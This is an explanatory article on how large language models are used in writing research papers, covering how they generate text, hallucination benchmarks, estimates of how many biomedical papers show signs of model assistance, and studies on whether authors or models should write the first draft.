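# Generative AI in academic writing: where language models help a research paper and where they weaken it

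## What a research paper must do and how language models write

Generative AI in academic writing is the use of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help write research papers. A researcher might use a model to clarify a clumsy paragraph, draft an introduction from notes, or write the whole manuscript with access to the data files. The practice grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 most new biomedical papers showed traces of it. It can greatly help scientists who work in a second language. But a paper also has to give other researchers good reasons to believe its claims, and a language model can write prose that looks well supported whether or not it is.

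### The parts of a paper

Most papers that report experiments or observations arrange their parts in the same order. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, analysed about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. The table gives the median length of each part in these papers.

| Part | Its job | Median length |
| --- | --- | --- |
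| Abstract | To give the question, the approach and the main finding in miniature; many readers stop here | 248 words |
| Introduction | To explain what nobody yet knows, why it matters and what the paper adds | 595 words |
| Related work | To place the paper among earlier studies and show how it differs; biomedical authors usually fold this into the introduction, computer scientists often give it a section | – |
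| Methods | To describe what the researchers did closely enough that others could repeat it | 1,270 words |
| Results | To report what they found | 1,852 words |
| Discussion | To interpret the findings and admit their limits | 1,179 words |

The parts of a paper constrain each other. If the introduction raises a question about deaths, the results need figures on deaths, and a discussion that answers a question about hospital stays doesn't fit the paper, however well it reads. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI at every stage of research, treats writing as a separate phase for a similar reason, since the author is still selecting evidence and anticipating objections long after the experiments are over.

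The parts of a paper also differ in where their content comes from. Much of an introduction restates published work, and a language model's training text contains a lot of similar writing. But the results section reports findings that nobody has published before, and the methods section describes choices, such as which patients to exclude, that may exist only in a lab notebook.

### Claims, evidence and hedges

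A claim is a statement that could be true or false and that the authors ask the reader to accept. Evidence is the measurements they made, or the findings they cite from earlier work, to support the claim. Reasoning is the steps and assumptions that lead from the evidence to the claim. Authors leave out the reasoning more easily than anything else because it is obvious to them.

A small argument from Holzwarth and colleagues' paper contains evidence, a claim and reasoning. In December 2025, half of the biomedical abstracts they examined contained the word *these*. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33% would have. They conclude that language models were used in writing at least 17% of the abstracts. The first two percentages are the evidence, though the second is already an extrapolation, and the conclusion is the claim. The reasoning is that, without language models, use of the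 word would have followed its old trend, and that nothing else increased it. A reader can accept both percentages and still doubt the claim, for instance by arguing that scientists have picked up the word from reading machine-polished prose.

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". Good hedges carry information. According to the title of the same paper, most publications "show signs of" assisted writing. Changing this to say that language models wrote most biomedical publications would make it an unsupported claim, meaning one for which neither the paper's own results nor a cited source gives sufficient grounds. Word counts can reveal that a model was used on a text, but not that it composed the text. An edit for brevity can introduce this error because the unsupported version is shorter and punchier.

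### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Writing a paper of ordinary length takes several thousand of these steps.

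The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, including scientific papers, and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. To predict academic prose well, the model must learn grammar and vocabulary. It must also learn the order in which things usually appear, because methods come before results in the training text and a sentence about limitations tends to lead to one about sample size. This training is enough to explain why models write fluent, well-ordered prose.

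The procedure has no step that checks a sentence against the world. Suppose the text so far ends with "The treatment lowered systolic blood pressure by". If the author has pasted the results table into the model's input, the figure in the table becomes by far the most probable continuation, and the model will usually reproduce it. Without the table, the most probable continuation is still a number of plausible size, because similar numbers follow such words in the medical literature. The two sentences look the same on the page. A sentence's probability measures how well it fits the text before it. Probable sentences are often true, because much of the training text comes from reliable sources, but this link is weakest for new findings and obscure details, which make up most of a research paper.

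A later stage of training uses human preferences. In its classic form, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. This is a large part of why current models follow instructions and write clearly. But people reward what they can see, and clarity, tidy structure and a confident tone are visible within seconds, whereas checking whether a cited trial really reported a certain effect might take an afternoon. This training therefore pushes models more strongly and steadily towards good form than towards accuracy on specialised subjects. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, where a pleasing tone earns no reward, but few statements in a paper's discussion section can be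 checked in this way.

Current systems can also search the literature, open files and run code, and the model then draws on the results as it writes. This closes much of the gap when it happens. Whether a system took these steps before writing a given sentence depends on the system and its instructions, and readers usually can't tell from the finished prose. Kong and colleagues call the typical failure "unsupported persuasion", meaning fluent, well-structured, citation-like text without enough evidence or judgment behind it.

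### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of factual questions to measure how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

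Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's own page, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. A model that gets 75 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% therefore gives about 15 wrong answers, not 59. The other ten responses are partial answers or refusals. At 4%, the lowest rate on the page, which two of Google's Gemini 4 models share, it would give one wrong answer.

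A low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits that description, Fable 5.2 answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 it doesn't get right, so even the most accurate model on the page is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline when it doesn't know.

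In a paper, this matters most for background passages that a model writes from memory, and much less when the author has supplied the facts. The benchmark also consists of separate factual questions, and it is hard to say how the rates carry over to a flowing paragraph, where a gap would look odder than a blank answer on a quiz.

### Degrees of help

The important variable, then, is how much of the content the model has to supply. In polishing, the author has already written every claim and asks only for better wording. The main danger is that the rewording slightly changes a claim. A readability score will not detect this, because it estimates difficulty from the length of sentences and words.

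In reorganising, the author still supplies all the material, but the model moves and merges paragraphs and adds links between them. Part of the reasoning then comes from the model, because an argument depends heavily on the order of its statements and on words like "therefore". In drafting, the author supplies notes, data or an outline and the model writes new passages. The model may fill gaps in the notes with what is usual in papers of that kind, which is one source of errors in drafted manuscripts.

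At the far end, a writing agent, a language model that works through many steps with files and tools, produces the whole manuscript. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, separates assistants that support an activity such as manuscript preparation under close human direction from agentic systems that plan and carry out the research and also write the report. Kong and colleagues report that The AI Scientist, an early agentic system, costs about $15 per paper, and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The quality of such papers is harder to judge. Kong and colleagues cite a system called CycleResearcher whose papers scored 5.36 on the scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, close to the 5.69 average for accepted papers. However, that score came from the system's own developers, and in Kong and colleagues' reading, near-miss papers tend to lack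 depth of argument and experimental rigour.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Asked to "improve this paragraph", a model may add a new reason, and an author who accepts it has moved from polishing to drafting, perhaps without noticing. Surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues tabulate suggest that researchers began with lighter uses. Of 816 researchers who answered between November 2023 and April 2024, 50% had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. In a survey of 5,229 researchers in the spring of 2024, 28% had used one to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Both surveys predate today's writing agents.

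### How common the practice is

Surveys depend on what people will admit, so several groups have tried to estimate language model use from the papers themselves. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1.1 million preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They had a model produce academic text, compared its word frequencies with those of papers from before ChatGPT, and worked out which mixture of the two best matched each month's papers. By September 2024, they estimated language model use in about 22% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 20% in introductions, compared with about 8% in mathematics abstracts.

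Those figures are now out of date. They count only sentences that a model had changed well beyond correcting spelling and grammar, not all papers written with some help from a model. The estimates also depend on which model and prompts produce the comparison text. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of this type that estimated 35% and 18% for the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024.

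Their own method, published in August 2026, uses no generated text. It starts from 379 style words, such as *potential* and *delves*, that could appear in any paper and whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped by 2024. For each word, they drew a straight line through its monthly frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025. The gap between the line and the actual frequency gives a low first estimate of model use, because many of the assisted papers would have contained the word anyway. On the old trend, 67% of abstracts would have lacked *these*, but the actual share was 17 points lower. Even if a model inserted *these* every time, it must have worked on at least 17/67 of the abstracts, or 25%. In general, if q is the observed share of papers containing the word and p is the expected share, the assisted share is at least (q − p) / (1 − p).

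No single word appears in every assisted paper, so the researchers counted a paper if it contained at least one word from a set. With a larger set, nearly every assisted paper qualifies and the lower bound gets closer to the true figure. But if the set is too large, nearly every unassisted paper qualifies too, and there is no gap left to measure. They tried a range of sets, discarded those with large statistical errors and kept the highest remaining estimate. On simulated data where they knew the right answer, the procedure was accurate to within two percentage points.

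For whole papers, the estimated share with some help from a language model is 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025 alone it is 89%, with a standard error of three points. The method counts a paper with one polished paragraph the same as a paper that an agent wrote from start to finish. The estimate also depends on the straight line. It is too high if scientists have begun to write like language models on their own, and too low if they have learned to remove the telltale words. The researchers concede that nobody knows which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be small next to direct editing. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley supports the estimate, with more than 70% of respondents reporting that they used language models for writing assistance.

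Authors seem to use language models most where the writing is interpretive. To compare sections of different lengths, the researchers took random 255-word excerpts from each. In December 2025 they found signs of a model in 68% of excerpts from discussions, 67% from abstracts and 32% from methods sections.

Countries differ even more. The estimated share of assisted papers in 2025 is 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom, based on the first author's affiliation. The British figure is the least certain, because British authors used most of these words long before ChatGPT. The share of their papers with at least one of the words rose only from 91% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. The formula assumes that every assisted paper contains one of the words. If only 98% do, the British estimate rises to about 40% and the South Korean one to just over 90%. The gap is still large,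 and it is consistent with authors using models to overcome a language barrier. In 2022, at least one of the words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%.

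## Deciding who writes the first draft

An author can give a model notes and results, ask for a first draft and revise it, or write a rough draft and ask the model to revise that. The finished papers may look alike, but an author who writes the first draft has to work out an argument from the results, while one who starts from a model's draft only has to judge whether the model's argument follows from them.

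### The case for letting the model start

The most obvious reason to let a model write the first draft is speed. Lin (2025) argues in *Techniques for supercharging academic writing with generative AI* that many researchers feel writing takes time and energy they could spend on science. In a Future Campus opinion piece, *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, a researcher describes giving OpenAI's writing tool PRISM the criteria for an Australian medical research grant, a guide to good applications, a title and one aim. The application was nearly finished after two hours and about twenty more prompts. The title and aim came from an application that had failed, so the researcher could compare the two texts, and the model's flowed more clearly. The researcher also admits to "little intellectual input" and tells the story as a warning.

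The case for letting a language model write the first draft is strongest for people who write slowly or in a second language. In *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, published in The Transmitter, science writer Tim Requarth cites a study in *Science* of researchers who adopted language models. They began posting a third to a half more papers, with the largest gains among non-native English speakers. As Requarth points out, the number of papers doesn't measure the quality of the science.

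The need for help with English is a reason to use a model, but it doesn't require the model to write the first draft. An author who thinks in Korean can write a rough draft in Korean and ask a model to turn it into fluent English, and the argument remains the author's own. Holzwarth and colleagues note that survey respondents often report translating their drafts with a model.

Some people need a text to react to before they can write anything, but that text could be much less than a full draft. *Timing Matters* (2025), a study of when writers should bring in a model while looking for ideas, recommends that they first think or outline on their own and then get fragments from the model instead of complete solutions. The worry is that seeing a complete answer early fixes the writer on one line of thought.

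### Writing as a form of thinking

The main argument for authors writing the first draft themselves is that writing exposes holes in their reasoning. Requarth gives the example of an aims page, the short statement of what a grant proposal sets out to do. The logic seems sound until the author tries to write it down and finds that fixing one part breaks another. After an hour, the author realizes that the problem was in the thinking. One theory is that much of a writer's understanding is implicit, and that composing sentences turns it into explicit statements the writer can compare with one another and with the goal. Decades of research support part of this by showing that students who write about material learn more than those who only study it.

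Suppose an author believes that a drug shortened hospital stays by preventing infections. To write this in a first draft, the author has to look up the infection figures, and may discover that they hardly changed. A model drafting from the author's notes could easily add "by preventing infections" as a smooth link, and the author, who already believes it, doesn't check it. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that passive proofreading lets sloppy arguments like this through, though they cite the danger from other work and did not measure it.

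One reply is that the benefit comes from expressing ideas in any form that lets someone else challenge them. Explaining a project at a lab meeting may do as much as writing about it, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed their ideas on long walks together. A conversation with a model might also work, and there is some evidence from working researchers that it does. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) gives figures from two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, which let authors try a Google tool that criticises manuscripts. The feedback was helpful according to 92.1% of participants, and 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported, but all the participants already had a written paper, so writing had not exposed every gap.

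Writing alone is not the only way to think through a paper, since an author who argues with a model about a manuscript has to state the reasoning behind it. But that doesn't justify letting the model write the draft, because an author who accepts a model's draft may never state that reasoning.

A more moderate reply is that authors should hand over the tedious struggle and keep the useful kind. Requarth once believed this but no longer does. The two are hard to tell apart, because being stuck feels the same whether an author is tired, can't find the right words, or has a gap in the argument. People also misjudge what helps them. In one study, participants learned to recognise painters' styles much better when different painters' works were mixed, yet 78% thought that seeing one painter at a time had worked as well or better.

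Expertise may not help much either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and trusts an "active" mind to resist its influence. But research shows that warning people about a biased AI doesn't help them avoid its effects. Still, it seems too strong to conclude that nobody can tell useful struggle from useless struggle, since the studies behind that conclusion mostly concern people learning quite different skills.

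### Experiments with students and volunteers

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025) compared both procedures in a course on cognition at Lund University in Sweden. Of 166 first-year computer science students, 118 agreed to take part. Each handed in a report of two or three pages on a technical interface, and could write it alone, draft it and have a model revise it, or have a model write it and then read and approve the result. The report was due the day before a supervised exam on the same concepts and also served as a draft for the final assignment, so students who skipped the thinking could do worse on both the exam and the assignment.

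| | Wrote alone | Drafted, then used a model | Approved a model's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam score, out of 26 (estimated mean) | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Final course grade, top grade 5 (estimated mean) | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.30 |
| Classmates who correctly guessed the method | 66% | 38% | 34% |

Estimated grades were highest for students who drafted first, but the differences could be due to chance. Compared with students who wrote alone, those who drafted first scored an estimated 0.37 of a grade higher (95% interval −0.15 to 0.94), and those who approved a model's text scored an estimated 0.25 lower (−0.87 to 0.35). The students also chose their own groups, and those who preferred to approve a report rather than write one may already have cared less about the course. No one recorded how much those students changed the text before handing it in.

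The peer ratings gave a clearer result. Each student rated three anonymous reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports drafted by a model scored 0.55 points higher than unaided ones for writing quality (interval 0.17 to 0.97), but no higher on whether the author seemed to understand the subject. Classmates correctly identified the model-drafted reports 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. When a student had drafted the report and a model had revised it, almost half of the guesses were that the work was unaided.

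In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minnesota randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight. All wrote a short essay on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over those likely to lead to jobs. One group had no model. A second could send three prompts and got replies of at most 100 words from a model instructed to give general guidance. The third could use the model freely.

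Both groups with access to a model asked most often for help with arguments. The limited group then used 35% of its prompts for major revisions and 20% for minor ones, while the unlimited group used 36% for minor ones. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Average marks were between 88% and 90% in all three groups. Students took an average of 22.5 minutes without the model, 27.8 with limited access and 30.4 with unlimited access.

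The limited group sent only about 20 prompts in total, so its 35% is seven prompts, and the gap in ownership comes down to three students. The model's instructions also differed between the groups, so the number of prompts may not be the cause. More importantly for deciding who writes the first draft, six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing on their own, so the experiment mostly compares two ways of using a model after starting alone and provides very little evidence about letting it start.

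Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the order more directly, with 393 adults in the United States. The participants played city council members deciding on a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents of mixed reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Each had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for fabrications, errors and repetition.

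Participants given 10 minutes scored 3.80 on average if they had the chatbot at the start and 2.75 if they didn't. With 30 minutes, those who began without it tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Getting it late seems to have helped, since that group wrote less one-sided essays than the group without it and made about as many arguments. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every condition, which fits Requarth's point that people can't feel the loss.

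Weighing conflicting documents is a reasonable proxy for writing a discussion section, and a much better one than giving an opinion on college courses. But the participants had known the subject for half an hour at most, whereas an author may have worked with the data for years.

### Evidence from researchers

No experiment described here had researchers write up their own findings both ways, once drafting first themselves and once starting from a model's draft. Requarth doubts that anyone will run the decisive study, because it would mean assigning established scientists to write their own grants or outsource them, then following them for a decade. A smaller trial, in which researchers write a single discussion section in one order or the other, looks feasible.

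The closest evidence comes from *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 297 people with a background in computer science, 80% of them students, to edit abstracts of 45 published papers. Each participant received either the original abstracts or versions that GPT-4o wrote from excerpts of the papers. Other researchers and graduate students then compared the edited abstracts with the published ones. Participants could earn a bonus if these reviewers accepted their work.

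Participants who didn't know whether a model or a person had written an abstract changed about 245 characters in the model's abstracts and 310 in the human ones. They found the model's abstracts more readable, and the more readable they found a text, the less they changed. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the model's abstracts more heavily than the human ones. The reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference well within chance.

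A model's draft can become an acceptable abstract with modest effort. But the model in this experiment worked from finished papers, whose authors had already done the thinking, and an abstract probably needs less new reasoning than any other part of a paper. All the participants also revised text they hadn't written, so the experiment can't show what they would have discovered by writing their own drafts.

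It does show what people do to a draft they are given. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed the keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. Before editing, the AI abstracts had better-built sentences than the human ones but scored lower for coherence. Both differences remained after about 300 edits per session. The coherence score is higher when neighbouring sentences keep to one topic and new information comes late in a sentence, so it is closer to a measure of cohesion than of logical progression.

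Among participants with at least a master's degree, knowing that a model had written the abstract reduced the share of restructuring edits by 16 percentage points and raised the share of wording substitutions by 19. Models newer than GPT-4o may well write more coherent abstracts, but the habit of fixing words and leaving the order alone comes from the editors. This suggests that whoever writes the first draft largely determines the paper's structure.

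Having the model revise also has a drawback. When Da Silva and colleagues used language models as editors, the models raised the weakest abstracts to about average but made the strong ones worse. A fluent writer therefore has less to gain from the model's revisions than one who struggles with English.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a much larger trial that did involve working researchers and their own papers. It randomised 34,340 preprints from the first half of 2024 to test whether AI feedback on a first version changes how authors revise it. Every author had already produced a manuscript, so the trial doesn't show who should have drafted it.

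On this evidence, an author with time should draft the argument first and use a language model afterwards. The evidence is modest and comes from students and paid volunteers.

### What to write down before asking for a draft

An author who still prefers to start from a model's draft can do much of the thinking in notes. They should cover four things, which for the Lund study might read as follows:

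- The question: does it matter for learning whether students write a report alone, have a model revise it or approve a model's text?
- The main finding, in one sentence: exam scores and final grades did not clearly differ between the groups.
- The evidence for it: students who drafted first got final grades 0.37 higher than those who wrote alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.94, and mean exam scores were 18.6, 18.8 and 18.1.
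- The limits: students chose their own groups, nobody recorded how much they edited the model's text, and all of them took the same course.

If the author supplies only the three average grades, a model could easily write that students who drafted first and then used a model "achieved the best results". That is true of the averages, but a reader would take it to mean that the method works. Given the interval and the self-selection, the grades don't support that conclusion, and the model can't account for the self-selection unless the author mentions it.

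Writing these notes may also help an author tell why a paragraph is hard to write. If the author can easily state the main finding in one plain sentence, the problem is probably the wording, and a model can help. If the author keeps changing the finding, the argument isn't ready, but a model asked for a draft will usually produce a fluent one anyway.

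## Organising the argument

An author who has notes on a finding, its evidence and its limits still has to arrange them so that a reader can follow how they connect. Language models are good at dividing text into sections, opening each paragraph with a topic sentence, and putting words like "however" and "therefore" where readers expect them. But a text can have all of these features and still fail as an argument, and a tidy structure makes the failure harder to notice.

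### A "therefore" without a reason

Cohesion means the surface links between sentences, such as "however" and "therefore". Logical progression is the property that each step of an argument follows from, or is needed by, the steps around it. Either can exist without the other. "The freezer failed overnight. We discarded the samples" has no connecting word, and readers see the reason anyway. The opposite case is harder to spot. Here is a constructed paragraph from an imaginary trial at a clinic:

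> Text-message reminders are cheap and easy to send. In our trial, patients who received them missed 12% of their appointments, compared with 19% for other patients. Moreover, missed appointments delay treatment. Therefore, text-message reminders improve patients' health.

Every sentence is plausible, and "Therefore" comes where a conclusion usually goes, but the trial measured attendance and the conclusion is about health. To connect the two, a reader has to accept that patients who came because of a reminder started treatment earlier and became healthier as a result. The paragraph has no evidence for either step. The sentence about cost plays no part in the argument.

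Replacing "Therefore" with "This suggests that" wouldn't repair the paragraph. It would sound more careful, but attendance figures would still be the only evidence for a claim about health. If the trial collected data on health, the author can add them. Otherwise the conclusion has to shrink:

> In our trial, patients who received text-message reminders missed 12% of their appointments, compared with 19% for other patients. Earlier studies found that missed appointments delay treatment, so reminders could help some patients start treatment sooner. We did not record when treatment began or whether patients' health improved.

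The author would have to cite those earlier studies, and the sentence about cost can move to a paragraph about whether clinics can afford reminders.

*LogicTree* (2026), a writing tool that stores a manuscript as a tree of small units, checks cohesion and argument separately. The cohesion check compares neighbouring units and issues a warning if the connection is plausible but abrupt, or an error if the next unit doesn't continue the topic, as when evidence about demand for programming skills is followed by a remark about remote work. The faulty reminder paragraph would probably pass the cohesion check, because each sentence stays close to the topic of the one before. The argument check uses roles adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a warrant is the assumption that connects evidence to a claim. The reminder paragraph doesn't support its warrant, that better attendance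 leads to better health.

### Why models are good at visible structure

Headings, topic sentences and section order recur in nearly every paper a model trains on, but the reason a particular result supports a particular conclusion may appear in only one paper, or only in the author's head. Some current models already follow the usual sequence closely in introductions. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) lists Claude among the models whose structures come closest to the human originals.

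*Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) draws together five studies that compared 145 ChatGPT essays with 145 by British undergraduates. The ChatGPT essays relied heavily on "moreover" and "in addition", and on phrases that announce the next stage, such as "this essay will". The students' essays were less polished, but they used a wider range of links, including ones that mark consequences, and rephrased their points more often.

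A writer who uses "therefore" claims that one point follows from another, which can be wrong, while "moreover" only signals that another point is coming. A text connected mostly by "moreover" is a list, and its points could be reordered without losing anything. However, the essays were short, covered subjects like boxing and the lottery, and came from one version of ChatGPT with fairly generic prompts. A current model working from a researcher's notes may well do better.

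Some tests of machine writing also mix the two properties. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) scores the "logical coherence" of outlines in machine-written literature surveys on a five-point scale. The criteria for low marks include conceptual gaps and illogical jumps, but the top mark is for a "seamless flow of ideas". A developer who trains a model to do well on such a scale could raise its score by improving only the transitions.

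### Asking a model to improve an argument

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, tested how language models rewrite other people's arguments. They asked six models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, and applied 57 measures to the results. They looked most closely at the strongest of the six, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Llama 3.1 mostly merged sentences. On three successive drafts of one set of student essays, it averaged between 5.5 and 7.8 merges per essay and added fewer than 0.5 new sentences. After its edits, a classifier labelled about 5 to 9 fewer sentences per essay as premises (reasons for a claim). Huber and Niklaus suspect that the model merged premises into other sentences rather than dropping them, but the classifier is only 77% accurate, so its counts can't confirm this.

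Language models that rated the texts for coherence and persuasiveness scored the rewritten versions higher in nearly every case. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of the texts.

Huber and Niklaus then compared ten rewrites from each set of texts with the originals. When an essay made one claim per paragraph, Llama 3.1 kept that structure and often added a headline stating each paragraph's claim. It did not appear to check the logic. One essay argued that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs, but didn't properly explain how, and the model neither explained the claim nor removed it. A headline makes such a gap easier to miss because the paragraph now looks like a finished part of the argument.

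That model dates from 2024, and current ones reason far better on mathematics and code. It is less clear whether this carries over to scientific argument. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) covers seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, including identifying the arguments in a text and writing replies to reviewers. Even frontier models with strong general reasoning struggled with them. Training that took models through the steps of an argument improved their results substantially, so the weakness may not last.

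These tasks measure whether a model can handle an argument when asked to. A model asked only to make a paragraph clearer may not look for gaps it could have found. The instruction seems to matter a lot. The Google tool that found gaps in theorists' papers was told to criticise them, while the models in *CLEAR* were told to improve the text. Repeating the *CLEAR* reading with a current model and real research papers would be more informative than either.

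### Whole manuscripts

When a writing agent produces an entire paper, it has to organise the argument as well as write the sentences. In *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that turns a summary of an idea and a log of experimental results into a finished manuscript. One agent first outlines the points each section should make. Others then search the literature, draw figures and write the draft, which a final agent revises in response to simulated reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro does most of the writing.

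The test materials came from 200 papers accepted at two leading AI conferences. A model used each published paper to reconstruct the notes its authors might have had. Eleven AI researchers made 180 paired comparisons of manuscripts on 40 of these topics, without knowing who or what had written them. On overall quality, PaperOrchestra's win rate was 14 to 38 percentage points higher than those of two simpler automated systems, but it still did worse than the human papers.

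The study can't show that weak reasoning caused that gap. "Logical flow" was one of six criteria for overall quality, and the guidelines defined it as whether the paper moves smoothly from abstract to conclusion, which is closer to cohesion than to logical progression. Missing information may also explain part of the gap. In the human comparison, the system worked from a summary of about 590 words with the mathematics taken out. When Song and colleagues gave it a summary of about 1,070 words that kept the equations, model judges preferred the resulting paper in 43% to 56% of comparisons and the one from the shorter summary in 18% to 24%. Giving the model fuller notes is probably a good first step for an author who wants a better-argued draft.

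The same study shows how cheap visible structure has become. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 scored the introductions and related-work sections out of 100 for papers from each of the two conferences. For organisation and writing, text from a single prompt beat the published papers in three of the four comparisons. One of these, with Gemini as judge, looked like this:

| | Text from a single prompt | Published papers |
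| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation and writing | 77 | 74 |
| Critical analysis and synthesis | 53 | 66 |
| Overall | 43 | 71 |

Language models are doubtful judges of organisation. When they compared these sections side by side, their preferences correlated only weakly with the researchers' own (0.09 and 0.28). Song and colleagues found on inspection that the models tend to rate rigid formatting highly, such as paragraphs explicitly arranged into problem, gap and solution, while experts prefer dense factual text with a narrative running through it. An author who asks a model whether a paper is well organised may therefore get an assessment of its layout.

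In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts in medical AI to score papers separately for coherence, defined as logical flow and internal consistency, and clarity, defined as precise and concise explanation. The experts read 20 papers on grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, without knowing their origin. An automated system had written five of them, and the other 15 were highly cited human papers from three conferences.

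The system's papers were competitive with the human ones on both scores. The clearest gap was in the coverage of the experiments, where the system's papers averaged 3.44 out of 5 and the human papers 3.68. Experts distinguished more between the two qualities in their written comments, praising the clear presentation but placing logical coherence, along with experimental design, in the "solid mid-range".

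This is a good result for the system, but five papers on one task is a small sample. A paper on image classification also has a familiar argument, in which a new method beats older ones on a standard dataset and further tests show which parts of it helped. The system takes its overall structure from the most relevant published papers, which works well for standard arguments. An unusual result, or one that contradicts the paper's own hypothesis, would be a harder test.

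### Short structured abstracts

Models matched human authors earliest in structured abstracts, where the journal or conference sets the headings and each part needs only a few sentences. Holland, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Medical Research Abstracts Written by Surgical Trainees and Senior Surgeons*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the analysed data from ten surgical studies, background reading, and earlier abstracts from the same group as style examples. Five surgeons graded four versions of each abstract without knowing who wrote them: a trainee's first draft, the version a senior surgeon had edited and submitted, and one from each model.

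All four versions had a median score of 7 out of 10. On a 20-point scale, the senior surgeon's version had a median of 15 and the other three had medians of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surgeons ranked GPT-4's version first 16 times out of 50, the trainee's 14 times, the senior surgeon's 13 times and GPT-3.5's 7 times.

By 2024, a model could write an abstract that experienced surgeons rated about as highly as their colleagues' work. But the graders also saw no clear difference between a novice's unedited draft and the version a senior surgeon had corrected. Either the corrections made very little difference or the grading was too coarse to detect their effect. If the grading was too coarse, it could also have missed differences between the models and the surgeons.

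Newer models have produced similar results. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write abstracts from the text of 15 published urology studies, and eight urologists rated the abstracts. Only GPT-5.5's scored lower than the human-written ones for quality, and credibility ratings didn't differ. As in the earlier test of GPT-4o's abstracts, the models worked from finished papers.

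Published abstracts are also a fairly low standard for comparison. Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, scored the abstracts of 651 randomised surgical trials against a checklist based on CONSORT, the reporting standard for such trials, and the average was 9.06 out of 25. An abstract can therefore read as well as the published one and still leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the trial.

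### Checking the argument paragraph by paragraph

Reading a polished draft from start to finish is a poor way to find missing steps, because each sentence prepares the reader to accept the next. It is better to strip the prose away:

1. Write one sentence for each paragraph that states its claim. A reader must be able to disagree with it. "Reminders and attendance" is a topic, while "reminders reduced missed appointments" is a claim.
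2. Next to each claim, list everything it depends on, including results, cited studies, earlier claims and assumptions that the text leaves out.
3. Look for each of these in the paper, and mark any that the paper neither shows nor cites.
4. Go through the list again and mark any claim that no other claim needs.

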